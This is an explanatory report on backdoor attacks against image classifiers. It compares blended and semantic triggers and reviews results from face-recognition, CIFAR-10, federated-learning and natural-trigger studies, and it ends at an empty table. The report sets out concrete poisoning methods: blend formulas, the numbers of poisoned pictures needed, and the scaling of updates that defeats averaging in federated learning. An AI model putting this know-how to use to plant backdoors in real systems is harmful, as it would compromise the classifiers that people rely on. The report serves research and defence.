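# Blended and semantic triggers in backdoor attacks on image classifiers: how each is learned, how well it hides and what it costs in accuracy

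## Backdoors, triggers and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "bird", "truck" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output in many arithmetic steps using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside such a network. The network classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a certain pattern, object or feature (the trigger), it returns a class an attacker chose beforehand (the target class).

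Much of the later work builds on *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on signs without a sticker, so anyone testing it on normal photographs would have found nothing wrong.

### How a wrong label becomes a backdoor

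To train a classifier, a developer collects thousands of pictures and labels each with its class. For each picture, the network outputs a probability for every class. A loss function measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the label as a single number, which is small when the labelled class gets a high probability. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then goes through the pictures in small random batches, adjusting each parameter slightly to lower the loss. After many passes, the developer measures accuracy on pictures held back from training and puts the model into use if the accuracy is high enough. This test doesn't reveal a backdoor if none of the held-back pictures contains the trigger, because the backdoor is never activated.

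Data poisoning means tampering with the training set to change what the model learns. It is a practical concern because few developers collect and label all their own images. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can leave corrupted images on the web for scrapers to collect, or send them directly to a service that gathers user data. Much of the older poisoning research aimed to make a model worse overall, which testing on held-out data would reveal. A backdoor attack preserves general performance and has a second stage, in which someone or something presents the trigger to the deployed model.

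Suppose an attacker takes a few pictures of dogs, ships and horses, adds the same small pattern to each, and labels them all "bird". The network can't fit these labels by relying on the features of dogs or ships, because thousands of unmodified dogs and ships keep their correct labels. The pattern, however, appears in all the mislabelled pictures and in no others, so gradient descent strengthens the parameters that respond to it and push the output towards "bird". Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks side by side, one recognising objects and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. Poisoned training combines both functions in one ordinary network without changing its design.

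In symbols, following Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, training on n clean and m poisoned pictures means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)}_{\text{clean part}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,t\big)}_{\text{poisoned part}}$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss on one picture, each clean picture $x_i$ has its own label $y_i$, and every poisoned picture $x'_j$ has the target class $t$. The developer only ever computes the total, and nothing in it marks where the clean part ends.

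With 100 poisoned pictures among 10,000, the second sum can have more than one per cent of the influence on training. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) explain in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that gradient descent gives more weight to pictures that the network currently gets wrong, and a network that has begun to recognise dogs gets a dog labelled "bird" badly wrong. The second sum is also easy to reduce. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks. Every time, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data.

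The two sums can conflict, however. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat the backdoor as a second task that shares its outputs with the main one, and observe that the tasks contradict each other on any picture that contains the trigger. This doesn't matter when the trigger is a pattern the attacker invented, because no clean picture contains it. But if the trigger is a colour of car, the clean part may hold many such cars labelled "car", and the network cannot get both tasks right on them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore require a naturally occurring trigger to be rare.

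### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered. If an attacker alters 100 non-bird pictures in a training set of 10,000 (1,000 in each of ten classes) and relabels them "bird", the poisoning rate is 1%.

The poisoning rate depends on the denominator. Wenger and colleagues divide by the whole training set, including the poisoned pictures, which is the more common practice. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) divides by the benign pictures alone. At 1% the two rates are nearly identical (100 out of 9,900 is 1.01%), but if a quarter of the training set is poisoned, the rate is 25% by the first definition and 33% by the second. The rate can also be calculated within the target class alone. If the attacker had altered 100 of the 1,000 real birds, that would be 1%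 of the whole set but 10% of the class.

The example is dirty-label poisoning because the altered pictures carry a plainly false label. In clean-label poisoning, the altered pictures keep a label that matches their content, so the attacker alters only pictures of real birds. Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures barely works. When Turner and colleagues tried this with the standard trigger, at most one of the ten possible target classes passed 50% success, even at 25% poisoning (which must mean 25% of the target class, itself only a tenth of the data). The network could already recognise those pictures by their content, so it learned little from the trigger. Turner and colleagues got the attack to work only after making the poisoned pictures harder to recognise by their content.

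Clean accuracy and attack success rate, both measured on the trained model, describe the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. A model that gets 1,880 of 2,000 test pictures right has a clean accuracy of 94%. The baseline for comparison is the accuracy of a model trained in the same way without the poison. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out pictures that already belong to that class, because assigning them to it is correct and doesn't show that the trigger worked. If the target class is "bird" and 200 of the 2,000 test pictures show birds, 1,800 triggered pictures remain. If the model labels 1,710 of them "bird", the attack success rate is 95%.

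The formula for attack success rate in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes all test pictures, even those already in the target class. This makes little difference for a strong backdoor, but a trigger with no effect would still score about 10% in a balanced ten-class problem. Wenger and colleagues report exactly 10% for face recognition models that have no backdoor and distinguish ten people, so 10% in their results is effectively zero.

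*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of typical values for ResNet18, a common network, trained on CIFAR-10. The clean model reached 94.7% accuracy. With a blended trigger in 5% of the training data, clean accuracy was 94.3% and attack success was 99.8%. With the trigger in 0.3% of the data, about 150 pictures, clean accuracy and attack success were both 94.8%. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the same 0.3% poisoning rate gave only 73.5% attack success. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the dataset and poisoning rate.

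Attack success rate is measured on pictures the model has not seen, so it also helps show whether the network memorised the 100 poisoned pictures or learned a shortcut. A network that memorises them one at a time, from their incidental details, learns nothing that carries over to other pictures. A shortcut is a simple rule from one feature to a class ("this pattern, so bird") that the network applies to new pictures, bypassing the features of the real object. Only a shortcut makes a working backdoor, although some papers loosely call learning one "memorising the trigger".

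### Patch, blended and semantic triggers

The trigger in *BadNets* is a small, solid, usually visible patch that replaces the pixels beneath it. A blended trigger is a pattern mixed into all or part of the picture by a weighted average of pixel values. The weight of the pattern, called the blend ratio α, runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (pattern only), and at low values a person may see a faint haze or nothing. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for face recognition. Its attack needed only about 50 poisoned pictures, added to some 600,000 clean ones, for a success rate above 90%. Other attacks hide the trigger in a slight warping of the image or a reduction in its range of colours.

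All of these require somebody to edit the image file before the classifier reads it. That is a strong assumption for a camera at a door, where the attacker would have to intercept the image between the lens and the software. A semantic trigger needs no such edit. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) defined semantic backdoors as those that produce the attacker's chosen output on unmodified digital inputs, and gave as examples all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe. The drawback is that a backdoor keyed to purple cars fires for every purple car, including those with no connection to the attacker. Such accidental activation is next to impossible with an invented pattern.

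Researchers have since used "semantic" for at least four different things. The first is the rare natural feature just described, which some ordinary pictures already contain.

The second is a physical object brought into the scene. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven such objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings, and collected 3,205 pictures with no digital manipulation. Definitions differ on whether such an object counts as a semantic trigger, even between papers by the same author. Bagdasaryan and colleagues included "a special hat or glasses that only the attacker has" in their 2018 definition, because the digital image stays untouched. In the 2020 paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead grouped physical objects with pixel patterns, because the attacker still has to act at test time.

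In a third usage, the trigger is an object edited into the picture. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to photographs of celebrities, following the shape and shading of each face. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes a similar method in which a generative model inserts a suitable object. The object is meaningful content, but the image has been edited, so only a test with unedited photographs can show whether a real pair of sunglasses would set off the same backdoor.

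The fourth usage differs most from the others. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) take a group of pictures that belongs to none of the classifier's classes and add the whole group to one of them. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the group is a category from a related dataset, CIFAR-100. The pictures need not share a pattern or object that a detector could isolate. Because the classifier has no correct class for them, labelling them this way does not contradict the main task, unlike labelling a purple car "bird". Findings about one kind of backdoor may therefore not hold for the other.

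From here on, "semantic trigger" means a naturally occurring object or feature that activates the backdoor without editing the input. This covers the first two usages and includes physical triggers, which are real objects present when the camera takes the picture. A trigger edited into training pictures counts only if the real object also activates the backdoor at test time. The report labels results on whole out-of-distribution groups as such.

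### Four meanings of "stealthy"

Papers on backdoors nearly always call their attacks stealthy, and the claim can refer to four separate things.

One way a trigger can hide is for the poisoned training picture to look normal. Chen and colleagues used blending to make a trigger that people would miss even while examining the poisoned pictures. A semantic trigger can easily meet this standard, because the picture may be an unretouched photograph.

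Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, note that an invisible trigger does not hide a false label, so a reviewer who misses the pattern can still notice that a horse is labelled as a bird. Turner and colleagues showed that a simple classifier, trained on 1,024 trusted examples, can help find such images. They ran it over 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, and inspected the 300 whose labels were least plausible according to its output. These included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would be expected to include fewer than one. The same check can be applied to an unedited photograph of a purple car labelled "bird".

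A third claim concerns the input at test time, which need not resemble the training pictures. Chen and colleagues, and later Turner and colleagues, considered triggers that are faint in the training data and stronger when the attacker uses them. Tajalli and colleagues found the same asymmetry in several newer attacks, and warn that a measurement of visibility means little unless readers know whether it was made on the training picture or the test picture. Semantic triggers are judged by whether they attract attention in their setting rather than by how much they change the pixels. Sunglasses, for example, attract no attention outdoors but may attract some at a passport desk.

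Last, the trained model itself may look normal. The most basic requirement is unchanged clean accuracy, which Chen and colleagues counted as part of stealth. An investigator with access to the network can also examine its internal representations of pictures (feature space) and its weights (parameter space). *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in feature space than visible patches do. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks and found none that was consistently stealthy in the image, the features and the parameters. Patch and blended triggers, which they group together, left small to moderate traces in the image and large ones in the features and parameters.

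## How a blended trigger works

Chen and colleagues write the weighted average that produces a blended trigger as

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $k$ is the pattern, $x'$ is the result and α is the blend ratio. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose that at one point the picture has the value 100 and the pattern has the value 250. At α = 0.2 the blended pixel is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130, which is visibly lighter. At α = 0.02 it is 0.02 × 250 + 0.98 × 100 = 103, which is hard to tell from the original. A colour picture stores three such values at every point, for red, green and blue, and the formula applies to each.

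Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives $x' - x = \alpha(k - x)$, so the change in a pixel depends on the blend ratio α and on how much the pattern and the picture differ there. A pattern value of 40 would darken the same pixel to 88 at α = 0.2, and a pattern value of 100 would leave it unchanged. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that no pixel can change by more than α times the full range. That limit is 51 levels out of 255 at α = 0.2 and about 5 at α = 0.02, and a pixel reaches it only where either the pattern or the picture is white and the other is black.

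The change differs from one picture to the next, but the term $\alpha k$ is the same in all. The network can learn this shared term, which also leaves a statistical trace. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, look for triggers where pixel values vary unusually little across the suspect pictures. The formula implies that blending in a fixed pattern multiplies a pixel's variance by $(1-\alpha)^2$. An opaque trigger reduces the variance to zero, but a blend at 0.2 leaves 64% of it and a blend at 0.02 leaves 96%, so the faintest triggers leave almost no trace of this kind.

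To confine the pattern to part of the picture, Aseervatham and colleagues add a mask $m$, which is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\big(\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to the original one. If α is 1, the pattern replaces the pixels beneath it, as the patch in *BadNets* does. Patch and blended triggers are two settings of one formula, and an attacker can also choose values in between.

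### Why the training and test ratios can differ

An attacker applies the formula to the training pictures and again to the picture given to the finished model. The attacker can keep the ratio low in training, when people may inspect the pictures, and raise it at test time, when a stronger pattern makes the attack more likely to succeed.

It isn't obvious that this should work, since the network has never seen the strong version of the pattern. A very simplified detector helps to explain it. Suppose the network computes a single score $s$, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and returns the target class whenever the score is above zero. Because blending is an average, the score of the blended picture is the same average of the two separate scores:

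$$s(x') = \alpha\, s(k) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x)$$

If ordinary pictures score −1 and the detector fires above zero, it has to give the pattern itself a very high score to fire on a picture blended at a ratio of 0.02. A score of 60 is enough, because the blended picture then scores 0.02 × 60 − 0.98 = 0.22. At a test ratio of 0.2, the same detector gives 11.2. It fires at every ratio higher than the one used in training, up to a ratio of 1, where the picture is only the pattern.

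A detector trained at a high blend ratio may not fire at a lower one. If the attacker trains at 0.2, a pattern score of 9 is enough to fit the poisoned pictures, because 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 = 1. At a test ratio of 0.05, the same detector gives 0.05 × 9 − 0.95 = −0.5 and doesn't fire. Training doesn't make it more sensitive, because the training set contains clean pictures and pictures blended at 0.2 but nothing between them. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it predicts the main pattern in the experiments below.

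### The face-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues used a collection of faces taken from YouTube videos. After removing people with fewer than 100 pictures, they had about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They divided these into three separate sets for training, making poisoned pictures and testing, so that the simulated attacker never used the developer's data. To make the poison, they blended a pattern into randomly chosen faces and labelled them all as one target person.

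The classifier was DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network trained from scratch on pictures of 47 × 55 pixels. Some people had far more pictures than others, so each pass through the data drew 90 pictures per person, or 115,470 in total. The smallest number of blended poison pictures in the main experiment was 115, which is 0.1% of the number drawn in one pass, or about 0.02% of the whole collection.

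An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85. With 1,283 possible answers, a trigger that had no effect would have a success rate close to zero.

One pattern was a cartoon of Hello Kitty, and the other was random noise, with every pixel value drawn independently between 0 and 255. Chen and colleagues obtained these attack success rates:

| Pattern | Training ratio | Poisoned pictures | Test ratio 0.1 | Test ratio 0.2 | Test ratio 0.5 |
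|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37% | 83% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93% | 99.9% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24% | 75% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 84% | 99.6% | not reported |
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 3% | 38% | 69% |
| Random | 0.1 | 577 | 28% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 2% | 54% | 97% |
| Random | 0.2 | 577 | 7% | 75% | 99.97% |

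In every row, a stronger pattern at test time works better, even when it is many times stronger than in any training picture. With 115 training pictures blended at a ratio of 0.02, the Hello Kitty pattern succeeded 37% of the time at a test ratio of 0.1 and 83% of the time at 0.2. When Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned models the pattern without a face, they always identified it as the target person, as a simple detector of the pattern would. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model except at the largest doses.

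The effect of the training ratio is less clear. At a test ratio of 0.1, the Hello Kitty pattern with 577 pictures did better after training at 0.02 than at 0.05 (93% against 84%). With 230 pictures, it did worse (48% against 59%). Differences of this size may come from chance variation between training runs.

These attacks needed many more pictures than another attack Chen and colleagues tried, whose trigger was a single photograph of a face. Five copies of that photograph, each with slight noise added, gave 100% success in all ten trials. Blended attacks are harder because the pattern must work on faces that the network has never seen with it.

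### Why random noise is harder to see

Chen and colleagues found random noise much harder to notice than the Hello Kitty image at the same blend ratio. At 0.2, Hello Kitty looks like a watermark across the face, while the noise is still hard to see. This partly offsets the higher training ratio that the noise needs. With 115 pictures blended at 0.2, the noise reached 97% success at a test ratio of 0.5.

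They don't explain why the cartoon is easier to see than the noise, but the likely reason is that noise has no structure larger than a pixel. A cartoon has broad areas of one colour, so blending it shifts hundreds of neighbouring pixels in the same direction. If a white area of the cartoon (value 250) falls on skin (value 100), the skin under it brightens by 30 levels at α = 0.2, and the edge of the brighter area forms a familiar outline.

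Noise brightens some pixels and darkens others. At α = 0.2, values drawn evenly from 0 to 255 vary by about 15 levels (one standard deviation) from pixel to pixel. Over a block of 10 × 10 pixels these shifts largely cancel, and the average varies by only about 1.5 levels. A viewer looking at the whole block sees slight grain and a small loss of contrast. The blend ratio is therefore a poor measure of visibility when the patterns differ, because it limits how much each pixel can change, but people also notice how the changes are arranged.

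### Glasses, pasted and blended

Blending a pattern across a whole face requires editing the image file, so Chen and colleagues also tried patterns that a person could wear. They used pictures of purple sunglasses and of reading glasses with thin black frames, which they first pasted opaquely onto faces in both the training and test images. With medium-sized glasses and 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time for either pair.

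They then blended the glasses into the training pictures at 0.2 and pasted them opaquely at test time. This combines inconspicuous training pictures with a trigger that resembles a real accessory. For medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 blended pictures were still enough for more than 90% success. Large black frames reached only 7% with 57 pictures, and medium black frames only 22% with 115. They needed 577 pictures to get every pattern they tried above 90%.

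Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. The opaque results fit this explanation. The thin frames were no harder to learn than the sunglasses when pasted at full strength, so their shape alone wasn't the obstacle. They became hard to learn only when the attacker faded them to a fifth of that strength, which left a small change at a small number of pixels. It seems that a pattern covering a larger area can be faded more before the network fails to learn it.

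The backdoor was also specific to the chosen pair. When Chen and colleagues put different sunglasses or reading glasses on the faces, none of the pictures was classified as the target person, even without the 0.85 threshold. The network had evidently not learned a general rule about people in glasses. But they tried only a few other pairs, so a closer match might still activate the backdoor by accident.

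### Photographs of real glasses

To test whether real glasses would activate the backdoor, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing black sunglasses and then red-framed reading glasses, from five angles each time, for a total of 50 unedited photographs.

For each test, the researchers held out one person. They poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 faces from the YouTube collection with an image of the glasses blended in. They report that the attack needed both kinds of picture to work. They tested the model on the five photographs of the held-out person, whose face had not appeared in its training data.

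Success rates varied widely between people. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% after 40 poisoned pictures (20 photographs and 20 edited faces), but the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses were harder to use as a trigger, like the thin frames in the digital tests. After 80 poisoned pictures, every person wearing them had a success rate of at least 20%, or one of that person's five test photographs. The experiment shows that a real object can activate the backdoor, sometimes even from a steep angle, but it is too small to estimate how often.

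Here too, opaque pasting achieved higher attack success than blending, with fewer poisoned pictures. This makes sense if the edited pictures serve to teach the network what the glasses look like on many faces, since an opaque copy looks more like the real glasses than a faint one does.

### A network with pretrained layers

Many developers take a network that somebody else has trained on a large dataset and retrain only the last layer for their own task. Chen and colleagues tested this setup with VGG-Face, a 38-layer network. They fixed the first 37 layers, which had been trained on 2.6 million clean pictures of celebrities, and trained the last layer on the poisoned data.

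The two blended patterns needed very different numbers of poisoned pictures. The random pattern (training ratio 0.2, test ratio 0.5) reached 99.9% success with 11, while Hello Kitty (training ratio 0.05, test ratio 0.2) needed 1,154 to reach 93%. The ratios differ as well as the patterns, so these results don't isolate the effect of the pattern. But with each pattern's ratios unchanged, the gap was far smaller on DeepID, a network trained from scratch, which reached 97% with 115 random-pattern pictures and 96% with 230 Hello Kitty pictures.

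A plausible explanation is that when the earlier layers are fixed, the last layer can only combine features they already compute, so the network can't develop a new detector for the trigger. Heavy noise may disturb those features in much the same way on every face, which gives the last layer a signal to use. Layers trained to tell faces apart may respond only weakly to a faint cartoon. Chen and colleagues didn't look inside the network to check this.

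Sunglasses were also harder to learn on VGG-Face. The medium purple pair needed 230 pictures to pass 90% when pasted opaquely. When blended into the training pictures, it reached 85% with 577 and 95% with 1,154, whereas 57 were enough to pass 90% on DeepID. Real glasses worked about as well on VGG-Face as on DeepID, and for one person in reading glasses they worked better. Clean pretrained layers can therefore considerably increase the number of poisoned pictures an attack needs, depending on the trigger.

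### Later measurements across blend ratios

Chen and colleagues trained with only two blend ratios for each pattern, and nearly always tested at the same ratio or a higher one. They could show that a backdoor trained on a faint trigger responds to a strong one, but they had little evidence on whether a backdoor trained on a strong trigger responds to a faint one. Later researchers varied both ratios systematically.

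In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with blended triggers at five ratios from 0.01 to 0.4 and tested each network at all five. With 5% of the training set poisoned, stronger test triggers worked well once the blend ratio was above about 0.05. Test triggers weaker than the training trigger were less likely to work. A higher poisoning rate generally widened the range of test ratios that activated the backdoor.

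In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a finer grid of nine ratios, from 0.01 to 0.3, to test a Hello Kitty pattern and a noise pattern on four datasets. The table gives some of their Hello Kitty results on CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-18 trained with 5% of the training set poisoned. A score near 10% means the trigger has no effect.

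| Training ratio | Test ratio 0.05 | Test ratio 0.1 | Test ratio 0.2 | Test ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.7% | 15.9% | 32.6% | 56.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.1% | 82.2% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.1 | 20.9% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 21.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 10.2% | 56.2% | 99.9% |

The attack works much better when the trigger is stronger in testing than in training than when it is weaker. A network trained at a blend ratio of 0.1 and tested at 0.2 gave 99.8% success, while one trained at 0.2 and tested at 0.1 gave 21.1%. Lin and colleagues call the first case generalisation and the second overfitting, meaning that the backdoor is tied too closely to the trigger strength used in training. Matching the two ratios isn't always best. At a test ratio of 0.1, training at 0.07 gave 94.1% success, slightly more than the 89.9% from training at 0.1.

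The top row shows that a training trigger can be too faint for the network to learn well. At a training ratio of 0.03, no pixel changes by more than about 8 levels, and even a test trigger ten times as strong worked only about half the time. Stronger test triggers usually work better, but in the second row success fell from 94.1% to 88.5% as the test ratio rose from 0.2 to 0.3, a drop that a single linear score could not produce.

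This lower limit depends on the pattern and the data. On CIFAR-10, the lowest training ratio that gave more than 90% success at any test ratio was 0.05 for Hello Kitty and 0.1 for noise. The corresponding figures were 0.05 and 0.07 on traffic signs, 0.03 and 0.05 on handwritten digits, and 0.01 and 0.03 on celebrity faces (where the poisoning rate was 10% instead of 5%). Noise needed a higher ratio than Hello Kitty on all four datasets, which supports what Chen and colleagues had seen with DeepID, though the gap is smaller than their choice of ratios might suggest. The low ratios for faces also help to explain how they could plant a backdoor at 0.02, which is too low for CIFAR-10. Faces cropped in the same way resemble one another more than photographs of frogs and lorries do, so a fixed pattern may stand out more against them.

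Both groups examined their networks' neurons (individual computing units) to find the cause. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly the neurons most involved in the backdoor responded to triggers of different strengths. Stronger test triggers moved these responses further from the responses to clean pictures, while training with a stronger trigger brought the two sets of responses closer together at a given test strength. Wu and colleagues found that in networks trained at a high ratio, a faint test trigger activated fewer neurons and its effect faded quickly from one layer to the next. These findings are consistent with the network learning a detector only as sensitive as its training pictures require.

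A backdoor learned from a weak blend generalises smoothly to stronger ones partly because raising α strengthens the same pattern at the same pixels, whereas enlarging a patch moves its details to different pixels. Lin and colleagues trained on the celebrity faces with a cartoon bomb patch 8 pixels wide, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time at that size. When they enlarged the patch to 24 pixels, it succeeded only 34% of the time, not far above the rate of about 28% for a trigger with no effect on that dataset. They attribute failures of this kind to the small overlap between patches of different sizes.

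Lin and colleagues also made physical blended triggers from translucent pink plastic sheets of varying opacity. They trained the networks only on digitally edited pictures. The sheets activated the backdoor when they were more opaque than the training trigger and failed when they were less opaque. They generally succeeded less often than digital triggers. An attacker can therefore sometimes use a blended trigger without access to the image file, but a sheet of pink plastic in front of a camera is much easier to notice than a faint pattern in a training picture.

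## How a natural object or feature becomes a trigger

To create a semantic trigger, the attacker finds pictures that already share a feature and changes only their labels, whereas blending adds the same invented pattern to every poisoned picture.

### From feature to backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds. The attacker can use only the striped cars already in the dataset, unless they photograph more. With a blended trigger, the attacker could instead blend any image into as many pictures as the attack needs. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* suggests that the limited number and variety of poisoned pictures may explain why researchers have studied unedited triggers so little.

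The attacker then changes the label of each striped car image from "car" to "bird" without altering the pixels. In a dirty-label blended attack, the attacker changes both the label and the pixels.

A blended pattern gives the network one fixed arrangement of pixel values to detect, but racing stripes vary in colour, width, angle and position, so the network has to find what they have in common. When an attacker blends a pattern into dogs, ships and horses, the network learns to label any picture containing it "bird". If every poisoned picture is a car, the network only has to learn a narrower rule, that a car with a stripe is a bird, and the training data doesn't show how to classify a striped boat. Thousands of cars without stripes keep the label "car", and the network must tell them apart from the poisoned ones by the stripe alone.

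An attacker using a blended trigger normally has to edit the test picture, while one using a semantic trigger can wait for the feature to appear or stage it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants car cameras to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, but a backdoored model makes the mistake in every car that runs it, with no further work from the attacker. An attacker who wants to control the timing would choose a feature that ordinary scenes lack, such as a very unusual car colour.

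### Green cars, racing stripes and a striped wall

Bagdasaryan and colleagues built the first semantic backdoors in federated learning, in which many participants train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, who train it on their own pictures and return the changes. The server then averages these changes into the next version. The simulation used 100 participants, with ten picked at random in each round, to train a small ResNet18 on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10.

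The researchers found 30 green cars in the dataset, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Each feature served as a separate trigger, with "bird" as the target class. They kept three pictures of each feature for testing and gave the attacker the remaining 27, 18 and 9. They added slight random noise to the attacker's pictures to help the model generalise, but didn't edit in any trigger.

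The attacker in this experiment could do much more than mislabel pictures, because it controlled its own training. It could make trigger pictures 31% of its training data by putting 20 in every batch of 64. By comparison, relabelling all 30 green cars in an ordinary training set of 50,000 would give a poisoning rate of 0.06%. The attacker also chose its own learning rate and number of passes, and multiplied its changes by 100 before returning them. This cancelled out the server's averaging, which divided each participant's changes by 100.

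When the server picked one attacker for one round, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did not suffer. Over the next 95 simulated rounds, the success rate dropped soon after the attack, recovered, and then declined gradually. The researchers attribute the early dip to the attacker's small training steps, which left the model close to versions of itself without the backdoor.

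They also tried data poisoning alone, in which the attacker trained on the mislabelled pictures but did not multiply its changes. A single round failed to plant the backdoor. Repeated poisoning could work, but the attacker needed 20% of the participants to match the full attack with 1%. A pixel pattern like the one in *BadNets* also failed under poisoning alone, with a success rate of 10%, the chance level. So the failure has more to do with averaging than with semantic triggers. For the same reason, the near-perfect success of the full attack doesn't show that an outsider could plant a backdoor by adding 27 mislabelled pictures of green cars to someone else's dataset.

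The test also covered at most three new cars with the feature, because each success rate came from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the same three pictures.

The striped wall worked better than the green cars, even though the attacker had only a third as many pictures of it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are more similar to the other participants' pictures, so those participants' updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor. In the main experiment, only the attacker had the trigger pictures. They report that if other participants have pictures with similar features, the attack still succeeds but the backdoor fades faster. In their word-prediction experiments, backdoors triggered by common sentences also tended to fade sooner.

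This fits with splitting the loss into a clean part and a poisoned part, since training reduces only the clean part after the attacker leaves. If the clean data include correctly labelled cars that look like the trigger, each round pushes the model back towards "car". If they include nothing similar, little in the data weakens the backdoor. Berta and colleagues likewise expect attackers who use whole out-of-distribution groups to pick ones that overlap little with the ordinary data.

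### Triggers already present in large datasets

Thirty images of green cars are too few for most experiments, and taking new photographs is slow. The 2020 study of seven physical objects needed more than 3,000 photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) therefore searched two large public image collections for objects that already appear together. If a collection has enough pictures of tables with pencils on them, researchers can relabel those pictures as "chair" and train a backdoor with the pencil as its trigger.

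One collection was Open Images, with 1.7 million pictures and an average of 9.8 labelled objects in each. The other was ImageNet, with 1.3 million training pictures. ImageNet officially names only one object per picture, so the researchers used labels from another network for the rest. In 20 pictures the researchers checked by hand, these labels missed 16 objects and included 14 that weren't there.

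The researchers turned each collection into a graph in which each point is a type of object and a line joins two types that appear together in at least 15 pictures. A good trigger has to appear often and with many different objects, which puts it near the centre of the graph. The simplest measure of centrality counts the lines that meet at a point. Another, called betweenness, counts how many of the shortest routes between other points pass through it. They tried four measures, and betweenness gave the most consistent results across the two collections.

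Next they chose the classes to poison. Each class has to appear often with the trigger but rarely with the other classes. Suppose the trigger is jeans and the classes include guitars and motorcycles. If many pictures showed a guitar and a motorcycle together, the network might link the target class to one of them instead of the jeans. The researchers therefore looked for the largest group of objects in the graph that are all joined to the trigger but not to one another. Finding it exactly is impractical in a big graph, so they used an approximate method.

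For jeans in Open Images, the group contained guitar, motorcycle, umbrella, high heels, scarf, skateboard, balloon and horse. For chain-link fences in ImageNet, it included several animals, such as the tiger and toucan, as well as pickup trucks and baseball players. The researchers kept only groups of at least five classes, with at least 200 clean and 50 triggered pictures in each class. They also rejected triggers such as hands and eyes, because people appear in so many pictures that the backdoor would often fire by accident.

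They then took ResNet50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on sets of about ten classes, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The table gives averages over several triggers and target classes.

| Collection | Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
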